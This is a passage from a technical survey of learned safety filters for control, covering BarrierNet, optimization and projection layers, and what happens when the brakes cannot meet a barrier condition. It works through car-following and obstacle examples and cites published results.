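This fixes both the derivative and the safe start, but the filter can't respond to anything learned during the run. The design also sets no limits on the action. During training, a slack variable lets the program violate the barrier for a penalty, so that an infeasible example doesn't halt training. Ma and colleagues remove the slack variable for testing.

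Another option is to train only the outermost coefficient, p_m, and fix the inner ones. The chain never differentiates p_m, so the relative-degree-one proof applies to the last link, and the 2019 theorem, which assumes fixed functions, covers the rest. This filter has less freedom to learn, but its network can still change p_m at every time step.

### Merging traffic and obstacles that change size

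In one of the original BarrierNet experiments, cars from two roads merged into a single lane. Each car had to keep a headway, its gap divided by its speed, of at least 1.8 seconds. Xiao, Hasani and colleagues tested ten trained models. When the training data came from an expert that drove on the safety boundary, the trained cars' headway fell below 1.8 seconds.

The missing derivative cannot explain this. The rule contains the car's speed, so h has relative degree one and there is no derivative of p to leave out. The time step is a more likely cause. A car that imitates an expert driving on the boundary has no spare distance to absorb the error that builds up between computed actions. Training on data with a margin would hide the problem, since the trained car would rarely depend on the filter to keep it exactly at the limit.

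The merging results therefore can't confirm the doubtful part of Theorem 8. Confirming it would require an experiment in which h has relative degree two and the coefficients fall during an approach.

The two-dimensional navigation experiment has relative degree two. A robot that controls its turning and acceleration drives to a target past a round obstacle, and the researchers changed the obstacle's size after training. The robot could still avoid it because h includes the obstacle's radius, so the constraint tightens as soon as the obstacle grows, without retraining. A network that had only learned to imitate the expert's route would have no such mechanism. The experiment supports the decision to keep h outside the trainable part. It is weak evidence that setting dp_1/dt to zero is safe, because a few successful runs don't show what happens when p_1 falls quickly near the obstacle.

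Ma and colleagues tested their constant coefficients more systematically on simulated points in a plane. They ran 200 trials for each type of problem and compared the trained network with coefficients drawn at random from the valid range. The score was the squared distance from the target, summed over the run, so lower scores were better.

| Problem | Random valid coefficients | Trained coefficients |
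|---|---|---|
| Relative degree two, one obstacle | 26.9 | 26.7 |
| Relative degree four, one obstacle | 34.3 | 32.2 |
| Relative degree two, two obstacles | 62.3 | 40.6 |

In the first row, the difference is smaller than the spread between groups of trials. Training made a large difference only with two obstacles. In a separate test with relative degree four, multiplying the learned coefficients by 3 raised the score from 33.9 to 65.9, and halving them raised it to 37.9. A less restrictive coefficient therefore doesn't always give a better route, so the network has something to learn.

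### Driving from camera images

In 2023 Xiao, Wang, Hasani and colleagues published the journal version of BarrierNet, which adds driving from camera images to the merging and navigation problems. As the 2022 driving study details, one network takes images of the view through the front of the car and estimates the car's position in the lane, its heading and the location of an obstacle, and the last layer builds its constraints from these estimates. The network also outputs the speed, the steering angle and the rate coefficients. The training set had about 400,000 images, with actions from an expert controller that had access to the true positions.

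In simulated tests of obstacle avoidance, Xiao and colleagues compared three versions:

- Without the barrier layer, the car crashed in 53% of episodes.
- With the layer and estimates from the camera, it crashed in 28%.
- With the layer and the true position of the obstacle, it crashed in 3%.

Most of the remaining danger thus came from the estimates. The theorem assumes that the filter receives the true state. If the network places an obstacle half a metre too far to the left, the filter keeps the vehicle away from the wrong part of the road. Errors in the obstacle's sideways position were the most dangerous, because they could put it on the wrong side of the lane. The network therefore still influences the value of h, through the estimated state that the filter uses to compute it.

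The last 3% is harder to explain. Xiao and colleagues suggest errors in the vehicle model and effects between time steps as causes. Their barrier has relative degree two and its coefficients change near obstacles, so if the program also leaves out dp_1/dt, that could be a third cause, and we can't distinguish the three from crash rates alone.

The researchers also removed the limits on the action during training, because these limits often left the quadratic program without a solution, and restored them afterwards. This works only if the expert's actions strictly satisfy both the limits and the safety constraints, and an unfamiliar input can still leave the program without a solution. The layer has a fixed number of constraints, but the number of cars in traffic varies, so the researchers set a maximum number of obstacles, covered each with a disk that the car's centre must not enter, and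 placed unused disks beside the road.

They also drove a full-size car on a snow-covered test road, mostly with virtual obstacles for safety. In sharp turns, the version without lane-keeping barriers was more likely to leave the road. In one test, the barrier layer steered round a car that the network's proposed controls would not have avoided. These tests are demonstrations on a handful of trajectories, and the slippery surface made the vehicle model inaccurate.

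### Actions that enter nonlinearly

All of this depends on u entering the dynamics linearly. In a common model of a car, the steering angle u_1 enters through its tangent, so the barrier constraint is no longer linear and the filter would have to solve a much harder optimization at every step. *Safe Neural Control for Non-Affine Control Systems with Differentiable Control Barrier Functions* (Xiao, Allen and Rus, 2023) avoids this by extending the chain by one more derivative. By the chain rule, du/dt appears linearly in that derivative. The quadratic program therefore chooses how fast to change the steering angle and the acceleration, and a numerical solver integrates these rates to get the actions.

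The action now behaves like part of the state, so its initial value u(0) must satisfy ψ_m ≥ 0. The usual choice is zero, which may not satisfy this for a car that already needs to brake. The limits on u also become barrier conditions, and they can conflict with the obstacle condition. Xiao, Allen and Rus acknowledge that the program may then have no solution.

The paper's proof works for a trainable coefficient on the last link, even one that depends on sensor readings, because that coefficient is never differentiated. The paper also proposes trainable parameters on the inner links. If those parameters respond to sensor readings during the run, their derivatives belong in the constraint, just as dp_1/dt does in BarrierNet. For a longer chain, some of their higher derivatives belong there too.

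In 100 simulated overtaking manoeuvres with strong noise on the car's laser scanner, h never fell below 0.7 with the barrier layer, so the car never entered the disk around the vehicle it was passing. With the same kind of network but no barrier layer, h fell as low as −51.6. The layer took between 6 and 38 milliseconds per step, depending on the solver, while the expert controller took more than a second. The noise was a milder test than the camera because, in the equations, the noisy scan feeds the part of the network that makes the proposal, while the barrier layer receives the state directly.

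## Layers that keep every output inside a fixed set

BarrierNet's last layer keeps every action within its constraints, whatever the earlier layers compute. The same idea works for other networks. Let f be a network with weights θ, and let C(x) be the set of permitted outputs for the input x. A final layer P moves the network's raw output into that set, so that

P(f_θ(x)) is in C(x) for every θ and every x.

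This is an every-value guarantee. C(x) must contain at least one point, and the designer must specify C(x) rather than have it learned in training. Simple versions are common, such as a tanh function at the end of a network that keeps each output between −1 and 1. The guarantee is harder to achieve when several constraints interact and the limits change with the input.

### The optimization layer and its gradient

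Amos and Kolter (2017), in *OptNet*, turned a quadratic program into a network layer. The layer solves

minimize ½zᵀQz + qᵀz over z, subject to Az = b and Gz ≤ d,

and passes the solution z on. Each of the matrices and vectors can be fixed, trained, or computed by the layers before it.

Training needs the derivative of z with respect to these quantities. There is usually no formula for z, but z satisfies a set of equations called the optimality conditions. Differentiating them gives linear equations for the derivative.

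A filter with one action shows how this works. The network proposes y, the limit is b, and the layer minimizes ½(z − y)² subject to z ≤ b. With a multiplier λ ≥ 0 for the constraint, the optimality conditions are

z − y + λ = 0 and λ(z − b) = 0.

Their differentials are

dz − dy + dλ = 0 and (z − b)·dλ + λ·(dz − db) = 0.

If the proposal is below the limit, then λ = 0 and z − b is not zero. The last equation gives dλ = 0, and therefore dz = dy. If the proposal is above the limit, then z = b and λ is positive, so dz = db.

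In the car-following example with p = 0.1, the limit was −2 m/s². If the network proposes an acceleration of 1 m/s², the layer outputs −2, as it would for 0.9 or 1.1, so the loss has no gradient with respect to the proposal. It does have a gradient with respect to the limit, which equals (−4 + 4p)/1.8. If p is trainable, the derivative of the action with respect to p is therefore about 2.2. With several actions and a single active constraint, the proposal loses only the part of its gradient perpendicular to the boundary. A later section covers the effect on reinforcement learning.

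The output has a kink where y = b. Amos and Kolter prove that if Q is positive definite and the rows of A are linearly independent, the layer is differentiable for all parameter values except a set of measure zero.

In the general case, computing the gradient requires solving one linear system. The solver has already factorized the system's matrix in the forward pass, so the gradient takes almost no extra computation. The forward solve takes most of the time, which grows with the cube of the number of variables or constraints. In 2017, Amos and Kolter put the practical limit at under 1,000 dimensions. Their solver handled a batch of 128 problems, each with 100 variables and 100 constraints, in 0.18 seconds, while the commercial solver Gurobi took 4.7 seconds.

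The guarantee depends only on the forward solve. A wrong gradient can make the network drive badly, but it can't produce a forbidden output.

### When the constraints are learned

*CG4AI* (Magnouche, Driouch and colleagues, 2026) says that OptNet enforces feasibility for inputs seen during the forward pass, "but not for arbitrary unseen inputs". If "seen" means seen in training, this is wrong for constraints that the designer supplies. The layer solves a new optimization problem for every input, during and after training, so an input that never occurred in training also gets a permitted output, provided its problem has a solution.

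When a layer learns its constraints, its outputs are guaranteed to satisfy only the constraints it has learned, which may not be the intended ones. In their main demonstration, Amos and Kolter trained a layer on 9,000 small Sudoku puzzles and their solutions without supplying the rules. They required only that entries not be negative, and the layer learned the equations Az = b by gradient descent. Its output on a new puzzle satisfies these equations, but the answer is correct only if the equations match the rules of Sudoku. Amos and Kolter therefore had to test the network on 1,000 puzzles held out of training. It did much better than a convolutional network, but the test does not prove that it will solve other puzzles correctly.

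CG4AI's own guarantee is tied to particular inputs. The method averages several networks, and a linear program chooses the weights so that the average meets the constraints on a list of inputs. A search then looks for other inputs where the average violates the constraints and adds them to the list. In the main application, routing traffic through a telecommunication network, the search is a heuristic and can miss violations. An exact search is possible for networks with one hidden layer. The method's advantage is that the finished average needs no correction when it runs.

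### Orthogonal projection in small steps

An orthogonal projection replaces the raw output with the nearest permitted point. *Πnet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025) presents a fast layer that computes this projection for convex sets, which contain the whole straight line between any two of their points. The layer handles linear equalities and inequalities, limits on single variables, several kinds of norm constraint, and combinations of these.

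For the constraints Ey = q and l ≤ Cy ≤ u, the layer introduces extra variables w = Cy. The equations Ey = q and w = Cy describe a flat set, and l ≤ w ≤ u describes a box. It's hard to find the nearest point in both sets, but easy to project onto either one alone, using a matrix multiplication for the flat set and clipping for the box. The Douglas–Rachford algorithm combines the two projections.

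1. Project the current point s onto the flat set, which gives z.
2. Reflect s through z, pull the result towards the raw output, and clip it to the box, which gives t.
3. Move s by a multiple of t − z, and repeat.

When t and z agree, the point lies in both sets and is the projection. In practice the layer stops after a fixed number of iterations, 50 in the benchmarks, and outputs z. z always lies in the flat set, so the equalities hold no matter how early the layer stops. The inequalities hold only in the limit, although for linear constraints the error shrinks by a roughly constant factor per iteration.

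In a small control problem, all 1,000 test outputs met the constraints to within 0.001. On problems with 1,000 variables, the network and its layer needed about 6 milliseconds each, while a conventional solver needed 10 seconds.

Πnet also avoids differentiating through every iteration. After convergence, another iteration leaves s unchanged, so s satisfies a fixed-point equation. Differentiating that equation gives a linear system for the gradient.

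Convexity is a serious restriction for vehicles. A robot may stand to the left or right of an obstacle, but the line between those two positions passes through the obstacle. Grontas and colleagues plan paths for fleets of vehicles with limits on speed and acceleration, but leave avoiding collisions between vehicles to future work. A barrier condition avoids the convexity problem because it places a linear constraint on the action instead of constraining the position.

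### Repairing the output with a formula

Min and Azizan (2024), in *HardNet*, do without iteration. Their layer handles constraints of the form b_low ≤ Ay ≤ b_high, where A and both bounds may depend on the input. It computes

P(y) = y + A⁺·[max(0, b_low − Ay) − max(0, Ay − b_high)],

with A⁺ = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹. Multiplying the formula by A shows why it works. Since AA⁺ is the identity matrix, each entry of Ay that is too low rises exactly to its lower bound, each entry that is too high drops exactly to its upper bound, and the rest stay as they were.

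HardNet's result is not always the permitted point nearest to the network's output. Suppose the constraints are y₁ ≤ 1 and y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1, and the network outputs (2, −2). The nearest permitted point is (1, −2). HardNet outputs (1, −1) instead, because y₁ + y₂ already met its constraint and the formula keeps that sum at 0.

The inverse in A⁺ exists only if the rows of A are linearly independent, so there can be no more rows than outputs. Suppose a filter chooses a car's steering and acceleration. The limits on these two actions take up two rows, so A cannot also include a barrier condition that involves both. In such cases Min and Azizan use an optimization layer instead.

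They also prove that if a family of networks can approximate every continuous function, then with the repair layer attached it can still approximate every continuous function that meets the constraints. On a test problem with 100 variables, 50 equality constraints and 50 inequality constraints, they report no violations and an objective value of −14.10, compared with −14.28 for a conventional solver (lower is better).

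Goertzen, Alim and colleagues (2026), in *HardNet++*, extend the repair to nonlinear constraints. The layer replaces each constraint by its tangent at the current output, repairs the output, computes new tangents, and repeats. Each step is

y ← y − Jᵀ(JJᵀ + εI)⁻¹·r(y),

where J contains the derivatives of the constraints and r(y) is the violation. The small positive number ε damps the step. Without it, the output could move only parallel to the boundaries of constraints it already met, and might never reach the permitted set.

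Under certain conditions, the violation shrinks exponentially towards zero. One of these conditions is that the gradient of the squared violation is zero only where the violation is as small as possible. Constraints that describe a round obstacle don't meet this condition. Suppose the permitted positions are those with ‖y‖² ≥ 1, and the network outputs the centre, y = 0. J is zero there, so the step is zero and the output never leaves the centre. This single point rules out a guarantee that covers every possible raw output.

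Goertzen and colleagues tested the layer on a wheeled robot that plans ten steps ahead around an obstacle. Over 100 starting positions, with 500 iterations each, the worst violation of the obstacle constraint was 0.0057. The worst error in the equations of motion was 0.058, about ten times larger. A planned position can therefore differ slightly from the position given by the equations of motion, and the robot may be unable to follow a plan that only just clears the obstacle.

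### Rescaling instead of projecting

Suppose the car's brakes can deliver 6 m/s² and the barrier condition requires braking at at least 2 m/s², so the permitted actions are accelerations from −6 to −2 m/s². A projection maps proposals of 1, 2 and 3 all to −2. The gauge map, which Yang and colleagues adapted to barrier functions, avoids this by stretching the network's whole output range over the permitted set. A tanh function keeps the output v between −1 and 1, and the layer applies u = −4 + 2v. This matches the values of v one-to-one with the permitted actions, and the derivative of u with respect to v is 2 everywhere.

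When there are several actions, v lies in a cube. If v is 70% of the way from the centre of the cube to its surface, the map places the action 70% of the way from an interior point of the permitted set to its boundary, in the same direction. This works exactly for any bounded set with flat faces and a non-empty interior.

The layer needs an interior point in every state. Yang and colleagues use the centre of the largest ball that fits inside the set, which a linear program can find. This centre may not be unique. In a long rectangle, for example, the largest circle can slide from one end to the other, so the centre that the solver returns could jump between neighbouring states. The invariance theorem requires a controller without such jumps, so a designer would need a rule that makes the centre move continuously.

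*Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (Schneider and Kuhn, 2026) uses a similar idea but accepts raw outputs of any size. Its layer draws a line from a fixed interior point, the anchor, to the raw output. If the output lies outside the set, the layer replaces it with the point where the line crosses the boundary. It then multiplies the distance from the anchor by a factor r, which grows towards 1 for distant outputs but never reaches it. The result always lies strictly inside the set, and no two raw outputs give the same result. The method covers all convex sets with a non-empty interior. Balls and sets with flat faces have a direct formula, while other sets need a one-dimensional search.

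In the braking example, take −4 as the anchor and r = 0.5 + 0.5·D²/(D² + 1), where D is the distance from the anchor to the raw output. A raw output of 1 has D = 5 and becomes −2.04. The derivative there is about 0.015, so the gradient is very small but no longer zero. A raw output of −3, which was already permitted, becomes −3.25. Because the layer changes permitted outputs too, Schneider and Kuhn recommend using it in training from the start, not to correct a finished network. If the best action lies on the boundary, the layer can approach it but never reach it.

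The experiments concern portfolios and taxi fleets, not control. In the taxi task, orthogonal projection served 72% of demand, while soft-radial projection and three other methods each served 84%. This suggests that lost gradients can hurt performance, though the size of the effect depends on the task.

| Layer | Constraints | Satisfaction | Reported violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Πnet | Convex | Equalities exact, inequalities in the limit | At most 0.001 in all 1,000 tests of a small control problem |
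| HardNet | Linear, no more rows than outputs | Exact | Zero |
| HardNet++ | Nonlinear | In the limit, under conditions | Up to 0.0057 for the obstacle and 0.058 for the motion |
| Gauge map | Linear, bounded set with an interior | Exact | None in tests from five starting states |
| Soft-radial projection | Convex set with an interior | Exact, strictly inside | Zero by proof |

"Exact" here leaves aside rounding errors and solver tolerances.

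### What training through the layer gains

A designer could also train an ordinary network and attach one of these layers afterwards. The outputs would still stay inside the set, but the network would not have learned to allow for the correction. Grontas and colleagues give an example with the constraint y ≤ x, where the best value of y is x + 2 without the constraint and x − 2 with it. Projecting the unconstrained answer gives y = x, which is not the best permitted value. On one of their benchmarks, a network with the projection added afterwards was 2.2% from the optimum, while a network trained through the projection for about the same time was 0.2% from it.

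Yang and colleagues made this comparison for cruise control. The front car drives at a constant 16 m/s. The rear car has a target speed of 30 m/s and must keep h = gap − 1.8·v from falling below zero. The cost penalizes the squared difference from the target speed and the squared control input. They trained three networks of the same design. The first had no safety layer, only a penalty for violations in its loss. The second had a quadratic program as its last layer, and the third had a gauge map. The figures are averages over 20-second runs from five random starting states.

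| Controller | Cost | Safe |
|---|---|---|
| Network without a filter | 640.3 | No |
| Same network, filter added after training | 818.2 | Yes |
| Network trained through the filter | 258.3 | Yes |
| Network trained through the gauge map | 270.9 | Yes |
| Predictive control | 269.3 | Yes |

Adding the filter after training made the network safe but raised its cost. Training through the same filter cut the cost by more than two thirds and matched predictive control, which plans ahead at every step and took about nine times as long to compute. The differences between the last three rows mean little because there were only five starting states and no measure of spread, but the difference between those rows and the filter added after training is much larger.

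The costs are too large to be the time integral that the paper defines, because a car that stays between 0 and 30 m/s could accumulate at most 181 in 20 seconds. They would fit a sum over steps of 0.1 seconds. If so, a cost of 818 corresponds to a typical speed of about 10 m/s and 258 to about 19 m/s, and the added filter would have left the car driving much more slowly than safety required.

The advantage was smaller in the second task, in which two aircraft had to avoid each other. The added filter scored 2,557.6 (lower is better), training through the filter scored 1,900.7, and the gauge map scored 2,157.8. Predictive control was clearly better at 1,346.8, but it took 44 seconds to compute, compared with 1.3 seconds for the trained network with its filter.

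Min and Azizan found a similar pattern for a robot steering between two obstacles, using a control objective where lower scores are better. A hand-designed controller with a barrier filter scored 948, and a network trained through HardNet scored 519, both without violations. Some of that improvement comes from replacing a hand-designed controller with a trained one. A network trained with a penalty scored 480, but it violated the barrier conditions.

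### A permitted action now and a safe system later

All these layers guarantee that the current output lies in C(x). Whether the system stays safe over time depends on what C(x) contains.

Suppose a designer requires only that the gap to the front car be at least 5 m after the next step of 0.1 seconds. The rear car is 8 m behind, closing at 4 m/s, and can brake at 6 m/s². It needs 1.33 m to match the front car's speed, so it could easily stay outside the 5 m limit by braking now. But the constraint also permits it to coast, which shrinks the gap by 0.4 m per step until only 5.2 m is left. In the next step, coasting would reduce the gap to 4.8 m and full braking would reduce it to 4.83 m, so the car can no longer avoid violating the limit.

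Planning further ahead does not guarantee safety after the plan ends. The ten-step plans in the HardNet++ experiment avoid the obstacle at every planned step, but nothing requires the last state to be one from which the robot can stay safe. Wabersich and Zeilinger's predictive safety filter imposes this requirement through its terminal set.

The layer can guarantee safety over time if C(x) is the set of actions that satisfy a valid barrier condition and the actuator limits, and if the other premises of the invariance theorem hold. Yang and colleagues build their layers this way and explicitly assume that a valid barrier function is given.

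That assumption fails in part of their own cruise-control example. In their model, full braking at 30 m/s, drag included, slows the car by 5.5 m/s². On the boundary, where h = 0 and the gap is 54 m, the gap is shrinking at 14 m/s. Even with full braking,

dh/dt = −14 + 1.8·5.5 = −4.1,

while the barrier condition requires at least zero. The run that they plot starts at 30 m/s with a gap of 100 m, so the car has time to slow down, and below 25 m/s the problem disappears. But for a car that starts at 30 m/s with a gap of 54 m, C(x) is empty, and no layer can output a point from an empty set.

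## When the filter has no permitted action

Without actuator limits, every positive rate coefficient p keeps the car-following example safe. Real brakes have a limit, and with some values of p the car can reach a state where the filter's quadratic program has no solution. *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* points out that the controller is undefined in such a state, so the safety claim doesn't apply there. Unless someone has checked feasibility under the real limits, the theorem reduces to the statement that a system is safe if some controller keeps it safe.

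### What each coefficient demands from the brakes

Suppose the rear car drives at 30 m/s, the front car holds 16 m/s, and the rear car can brake at no more than 5 m/s². As before, h = gap − 1.8·v, and the filter requires 1.8·u ≤ 16 − v + p·h. The rear car can hold its speed until p·h falls to 14. If the policy keeps asking for more speed, the filter then lets h shrink exactly as fast as the condition allows, as e^(−pt). Solving for the speed gives the deceleration t seconds after the filter starts to act:

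14p/(1.8p − 1) · (e^(−t/1.8) − e^(−pt)).

This starts at zero, rises to a peak and falls again.

| p (per second) | h when the filter starts to act | Gap at that moment | Peak braking required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 25 m | 79 m | 2.9 m/s² |
| 2 | 7 m | 61 m | 4.8 m/s² |
| 5 | 2.8 m | 56.8 m | 5.9 m/s² |

With p = 5, the required braking exceeds 5 m/s² after 0.24 seconds, when h is 0.85 m, and from then on the program has no solution. Even if the car brakes as hard as it can, h falls to −0.97 m. At 25 m/s, the gap is then 44 m, but the headway rule requires 45 m. This violation doesn't cause a crash, but a filter meant to prevent collisions with a physical obstacle could fail in the same way.

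The car could still have kept to the rule when the filter started to act, because full braking from 30 m/s uses up 2.5 m of h and the car had 2.8 m. But the filter braked gently at first, and after about 0.02 seconds even full braking was no longer enough.

For this approach, the brakes can provide the required deceleration for every p up to about 2.4. Brakes that could deliver 7.8 m/s² would be sufficient for any positive p.

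### Globally and locally valid coefficients

A coefficient that works from one starting point may fail from another. *Learning to Adapt Control Barrier Functions Under Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (Kim, Kee and Panagou, 2026) distinguishes such coefficients from globally valid ones. Each coefficient has an inner safe set, the part of the safe set where the filter is meant to keep the system. A coefficient is globally valid if every state in its inner safe set has a permitted action that satisfies the filter's condition. The system can then stay in that inner set forever.

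In the example, a permitted action exists whenever p·h ≥ v − 25, so we can take the inner safe set to be the states that satisfy both this inequality and h ≥ 0. When the two sides of the first inequality are equal, the filter allows only full braking, which makes the left side fall at the rate p·(v − 25) and the right side at 5. The car keeps a permitted action if the left side falls no faster than the right side, which holds for all speeds up to 30 m/s if p ≤ 1. So p = 0.56 is globally valid and p = 2 is not. With p = 2, a car at 30 m/s with h = 3 m has a permitted action at first but loses it after 0.19 seconds.

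Local validity covers only the next T seconds. A coefficient is locally valid if the current state lies in the coefficient's inner safe set and the predicted trajectory, with the coefficient held fixed, meets the barrier conditions throughout that time. For example, p = 2 is locally valid for a car approaching from far away.

### Why rewarding speed raises p

When the filter limits the car's acceleration, that acceleration is u = (16 − v + p·h)/1.8. Its derivative with respect to p is h/1.8, which is positive everywhere inside the safe set. A loss that rewards speed therefore pushes p up whenever the filter is active. Raising p from 0.56 to 5 lets the car hold 30 m/s for another 1.6 seconds.

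The brake limit does little to prevent this. If the simulator caps braking at 5 m/s², the action doesn't depend on p while the cap applies, so those time steps contribute no direct gradient with respect to p. If the designer removes the limits during training, as Xiao and colleagues did for driving from camera images, they don't affect the loss at all. Penalizing violations helps only on the trajectories sampled during training.

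When the valid range is known, it is easy to enforce. Setting p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), as with s in the discrete filter, keeps p below 1, so the guarantee again holds for every value of θ. It applies only to these brakes, at speeds up to 30 m/s, behind a front car that doesn't slow down. For most machines nobody knows the valid range, so designers use other remedies.

### Slack variables

A slack variable δ ≥ 0 relaxes the constraint to

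dh/dt ≥ −p·h − δ,

and the program adds M·δ² to its cost, with a large weight M. The program now always has a solution, because a large enough δ satisfies the inequality whatever the car does.

The designer gives up the proof that h stays above zero. If δ never exceeds δ_max, the inequality guarantees only h ≥ −δ_max/p. In the example with p = 5 and a very large M, δ peaks at about 5.3 m/s, so the bound is −1.07 m, close to the actual minimum of −0.97 m. To use this bound in advance, the designer must know the largest δ over all states, which takes the same analysis as checking feasibility.

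A quadratic penalty also allows small violations when a permitted action does exist. If the policy proposes 1 m/s², the filter's limit is −2 m/s² and M is 100, the program returns −1.99 m/s².

Slack in other constraints need not affect safety. *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions* (Garg, Usevitch and colleagues, 2023) describes a common optimization program that combines a barrier condition with a condition that drives the system towards its goal. Only the goal condition has slack, so when the two conflict, the program can relax the goal condition and still enforce the barrier condition. The barrier condition can still conflict with the actuator limits.

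### Coefficients that rise when the brakes reach their limit

Another kind of filter, often called optimal-decay, makes p a decision variable in the quadratic program alongside the action and penalizes its distance from a preferred value. The relaxation is then proportional to h and vanishes at the boundary. With one constraint and h > 0, a large enough p always leaves a permitted action. But in the example with p = 5, the car reaches h = 0 while still moving too fast, and the required p grows without limit as it approaches. The proof that a changing coefficient is safe therefore does not apply, because it needs a bound on p.

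*Safe model-based Reinforcement Learning via Model Predictive Control and Control Barrier Functions* (Dzhumageldyev, 2025) uses reinforcement learning to tune the parameters of such a filter inside a controller that plans several steps ahead. In simulations of a point mass passing an obstacle, this tuning improved performance while keeping the system safe. Planning ahead helps because, according to the thesis, filters that look only one step ahead can become infeasible when the action has bounds.

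Parwana and Panagou built a general theory around changing coefficients. A barrier function is rate-tunable if, for each starting state, the coefficient has an initial value from which its own equation of motion leaves a permitted action at every later time. This initial value can differ between starting states. They prove that, for systems whose safe trajectories stay in a bounded region, the safe set can be kept invariant if and only if such functions exist and one action can satisfy them all at once. The theorem doesn't supply the equation of motion, and they call finding one non-trivial.

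Their algorithm approximates it one time step at a time.

1. Solve the quadratic program with the current coefficients and apply the action.
2. Use the model to predict the next state.
3. Compute the smallest coefficients that leave a permitted action in that state. With several constraints, a linear program finds values for which a single action satisfies them all.
4. Use the designer's preferred coefficients if they are at least this large, and otherwise raise them.

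In the car-following example, the smallest permissible value of p is (v − 25)/h. With h = 3 m and p = 2, the car travelling at 30 m/s runs out of permitted actions after 0.19 seconds. If the filter gradually raises p to about 2.6 while the car brakes fully, h never drops below 0.37 m. The car was therefore never in real danger, and the fixed coefficient was the only problem. If p = 5 and the car starts braking late, the same rule cannot help, because no action can save the car by the time the rule raises p. The algorithm plans only one step ahead and doesn't lower p early enough to prevent this.

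Parwana and Panagou tested the method on a car whose acceleration and braking were limited to 0.4 g. The car started at 20 m/s, 100 m behind another car that was moving at 10 m/s and slowed down for ten seconds. With fixed coefficients of 0.5 and 0.7, the quadratic program became infeasible before the 50-second run ended. With the method, the program always had a solution. The outer coefficient rose as the action neared its limit and later returned to 0.7.

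In another test, a robot had to stay between two moving obstacles. Adaptation lengthened the time before failure from every starting position tested, but did not prevent failure altogether. The paper describes its update rules as suboptimal and heuristic. The safety proof therefore guarantees that h stays at or above zero only as long as the algorithm keeps finding suitable coefficients in a bounded range.

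### Barrier functions that include the brake limit

A designer can instead remove from the safe set the states that the actuators cannot handle. Input-constrained barrier functions, which Garg and colleagues describe in their tutorial, do this with a chain of functions. The chain starts with b_0 = h, and each later function is

b_{i+1} = (lowest value of db_i/dt over all permitted actions) + α_i(b_i).

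Taking the lowest value makes the construction cautious. In the car-following example, b_1 ≥ 0 means the barrier condition on h holds even if the car accelerates as hard as it can. The inner safe set contains the states where every function in the chain is at or above zero. If each of these states has a permitted action that satisfies the barrier condition on the last function, a Lipschitz continuous controller that always picks such an action keeps the system in the inner safe set.

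Garg and colleagues applied this to the 1.8-second headway rule with a limit of 0.25 g on acceleration and braking. A standard filter reached the limit after 5.9 seconds, and the car left the safe set. The input-constrained filter started braking at 2.9 seconds and kept the car in the safe set.

They chose the functions α_i arbitrarily and used nonlinear optimization to search for states with no permitted action. The proof of invariance is complete only if none exist. Kim, Kee and Panagou (2024), in *Learning to Refine Input Constrained Control Barrier Functions*, warn that such a search can refute a barrier function but cannot confirm it. Training the coefficients would change the inner safe set, so the designer would have to repeat the search after every update.

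The tutorial also gives a construction that needs no such check for some systems of relative degree two. If h is the distance to an obstacle, c the closing speed and b the guaranteed braking, the new barrier function during an approach is

H = h − c²/(2b).

H is the distance that would remain after full braking. Full braking keeps H constant, so it satisfies dH/dt ≥ −p·H for every positive p.

The same reasoning works for the headway rule. For speeds above 25 m/s, let

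H = h − (v − 25)²/10,

and let H = h at lower speeds. Full braking then never makes H fall, so every positive p leaves a permitted action. If the designer replaces h with H, training may choose any positive, bounded p, and the every-value guarantee holds under the theorem's other premises. At 30 m/s, the car has to stay only 2.5 m away from the original limit.

This is the strongest remedy where it applies. It requires a guaranteed minimum deceleration in every safe state, after subtracting disturbances and forces such as gravity. The construction handles one constraint at a time, and Garg and colleagues list handling several constraints with limited actuators as an open problem.

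### Letting a learned predictor choose the coefficients

Such a formula is rarely available for robots among many obstacles, so Kim and colleagues search for locally valid coefficients while the robot moves. Their neural networks predict what would happen with each of many candidate coefficients, and the controller discards those that look unsafe. BarrierNet's network instead outputs a coefficient directly. In the 2026 version of Kim and colleagues' method, each update has five steps.

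1. Sample candidate coefficients around the current ones.
2. Discard every candidate whose inner safe set doesn't contain the current state. This check is exact for the given model.
3. Ask three separately trained networks to predict each remaining candidate's risk and how long the robot would move too slowly towards its goal. Discard candidates on which the networks disagree too much, since this suggests that the training data didn't cover the situation.
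4. Average the worst 5% of each network's predicted risks. Discard the candidate if this average exceeds a threshold for any of the three networks.
5. Among the candidates that remain, apply the one with the least predicted slow time.

An example in the 2024 paper shows why the second step matters. A point at position −1 moves towards a wall at −2 with a velocity of −2 per step, and it can change its velocity by at most 1 per step. Kim and colleagues call coefficients of 0.1 locally valid there because some permitted action satisfies the filter's inequality. But every action leaves the point at −3 on the next step, which is past the wall. Satisfying the inequality doesn't guarantee safety here because the state lies outside the inner safe set.

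The 2026 version also corrects the risk score. The 2024 score divided each violation by a factor that grows with distance, so a violated constraint for a distant obstacle could still get a low score. The new score is never lower than

λ_1·e^(−λ_2·m),

where m is the smallest margin by which the trajectory satisfies its constraints and λ_1 and λ_2 are positive constants. If the true score is at most λ_1, then m is not negative and the constraints hold along the whole predicted trajectory.

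The method estimates risk but doesn't prove safety, because the controller has only the networks' estimate of that score. Passing the fourth step means that each network assigns a probability of at least 95% to a safe score, which is useful only if the networks' predictions are well calibrated. Kim and colleagues set the disagreement threshold with conformal calibration on 200,000 simulated trajectories per system, and they prove that a new trajectory from the same distribution stays below it with a probability of at least 95%. This limits how often the method rejects familiar situations, but not how often it accepts unfamiliar ones or how often the robot crashes.

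Kim and colleagues argue that safety is preserved if each coefficient is valid for longer than the time until the next update. This requires a valid coefficient to exist at every update, which a short horizon can prevent even if the predictions are perfect. In the car-following example with p = 5 and a horizon of 0.2 seconds, p = 5 passes the check until about 0.04 seconds after the filter starts to act. By then, no coefficient can keep the car safe. With a horizon of one second, p = 5 fails the check while h is still about 13.5 m, and p = 1 is safe from there. The training data reduce this problem because the simulated runs are long enough for the robot to reach its goal, where a known controller can keep it safe. However, the algorithm has no step for when every candidate fails.

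### Collisions and travel times in simulation

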